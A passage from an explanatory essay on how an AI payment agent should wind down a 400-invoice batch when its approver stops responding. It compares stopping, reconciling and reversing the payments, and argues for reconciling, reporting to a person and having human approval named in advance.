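The agent then ends any helper processes, gives up its access to the bank and sends its report to a second person. Here the report would show 249 payments confirmed, one unknown, one awaiting approval and 149 not started, with the bank reference for the unknown one, so anyone in the accounts department could work from it.

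The remaining option, reversing everything as a saga would after a failure, is the worst one here. The 247 confirmed payments were approved debts, and reversing them would leave 247 suppliers unpaid. The suppliers might also have to agree to return the money. Some refunds would time out too, leaving about three more unknown outcomes if they did so as often as the payments (3 in 250). The agent also can't refund the three unconfirmed payments until it knows whether they went through.

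| | Stop at once | Reconcile first | Reverse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed payments (247) | Stay paid | Stay paid | Suppliers are owed the money again |
| Unconfirmed payments (3) | Somebody has to discover them | Settled or listed | Can't be refunded until they are settled |
| Unsent payments (150) | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Main risk | Paying twice after a restart | The check misses a payment still in progress | New errors in the refunds |

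In the Atomix example, it makes sense to release the flight if the hotel booking fails, because the two are of little use without each other. The invoices are independent, so paying 250 of them is useful even if nobody pays the rest. Reversing the payments would make sense if they were wrong, for instance because a fraudster had changed the suppliers' bank details. The company would then have to act quickly, and an agent that had stopped without leaving a list of payments would be little help.

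The harness should run most of this procedure, using fixed rules instead of the language model's judgement. The procedure should start soon after the approver stops responding, because idempotency keys expire and a bank may be slow to show a payment. A ten-minute wait would leave time for a phone call or a short break.

Even if the agent stops perfectly, 150 invoices remain unpaid. If some are due that day, the company will owe late fees unless somebody else has the authority to approve them. The company should name that person before the batch starts, since the agent can't appoint one itself.
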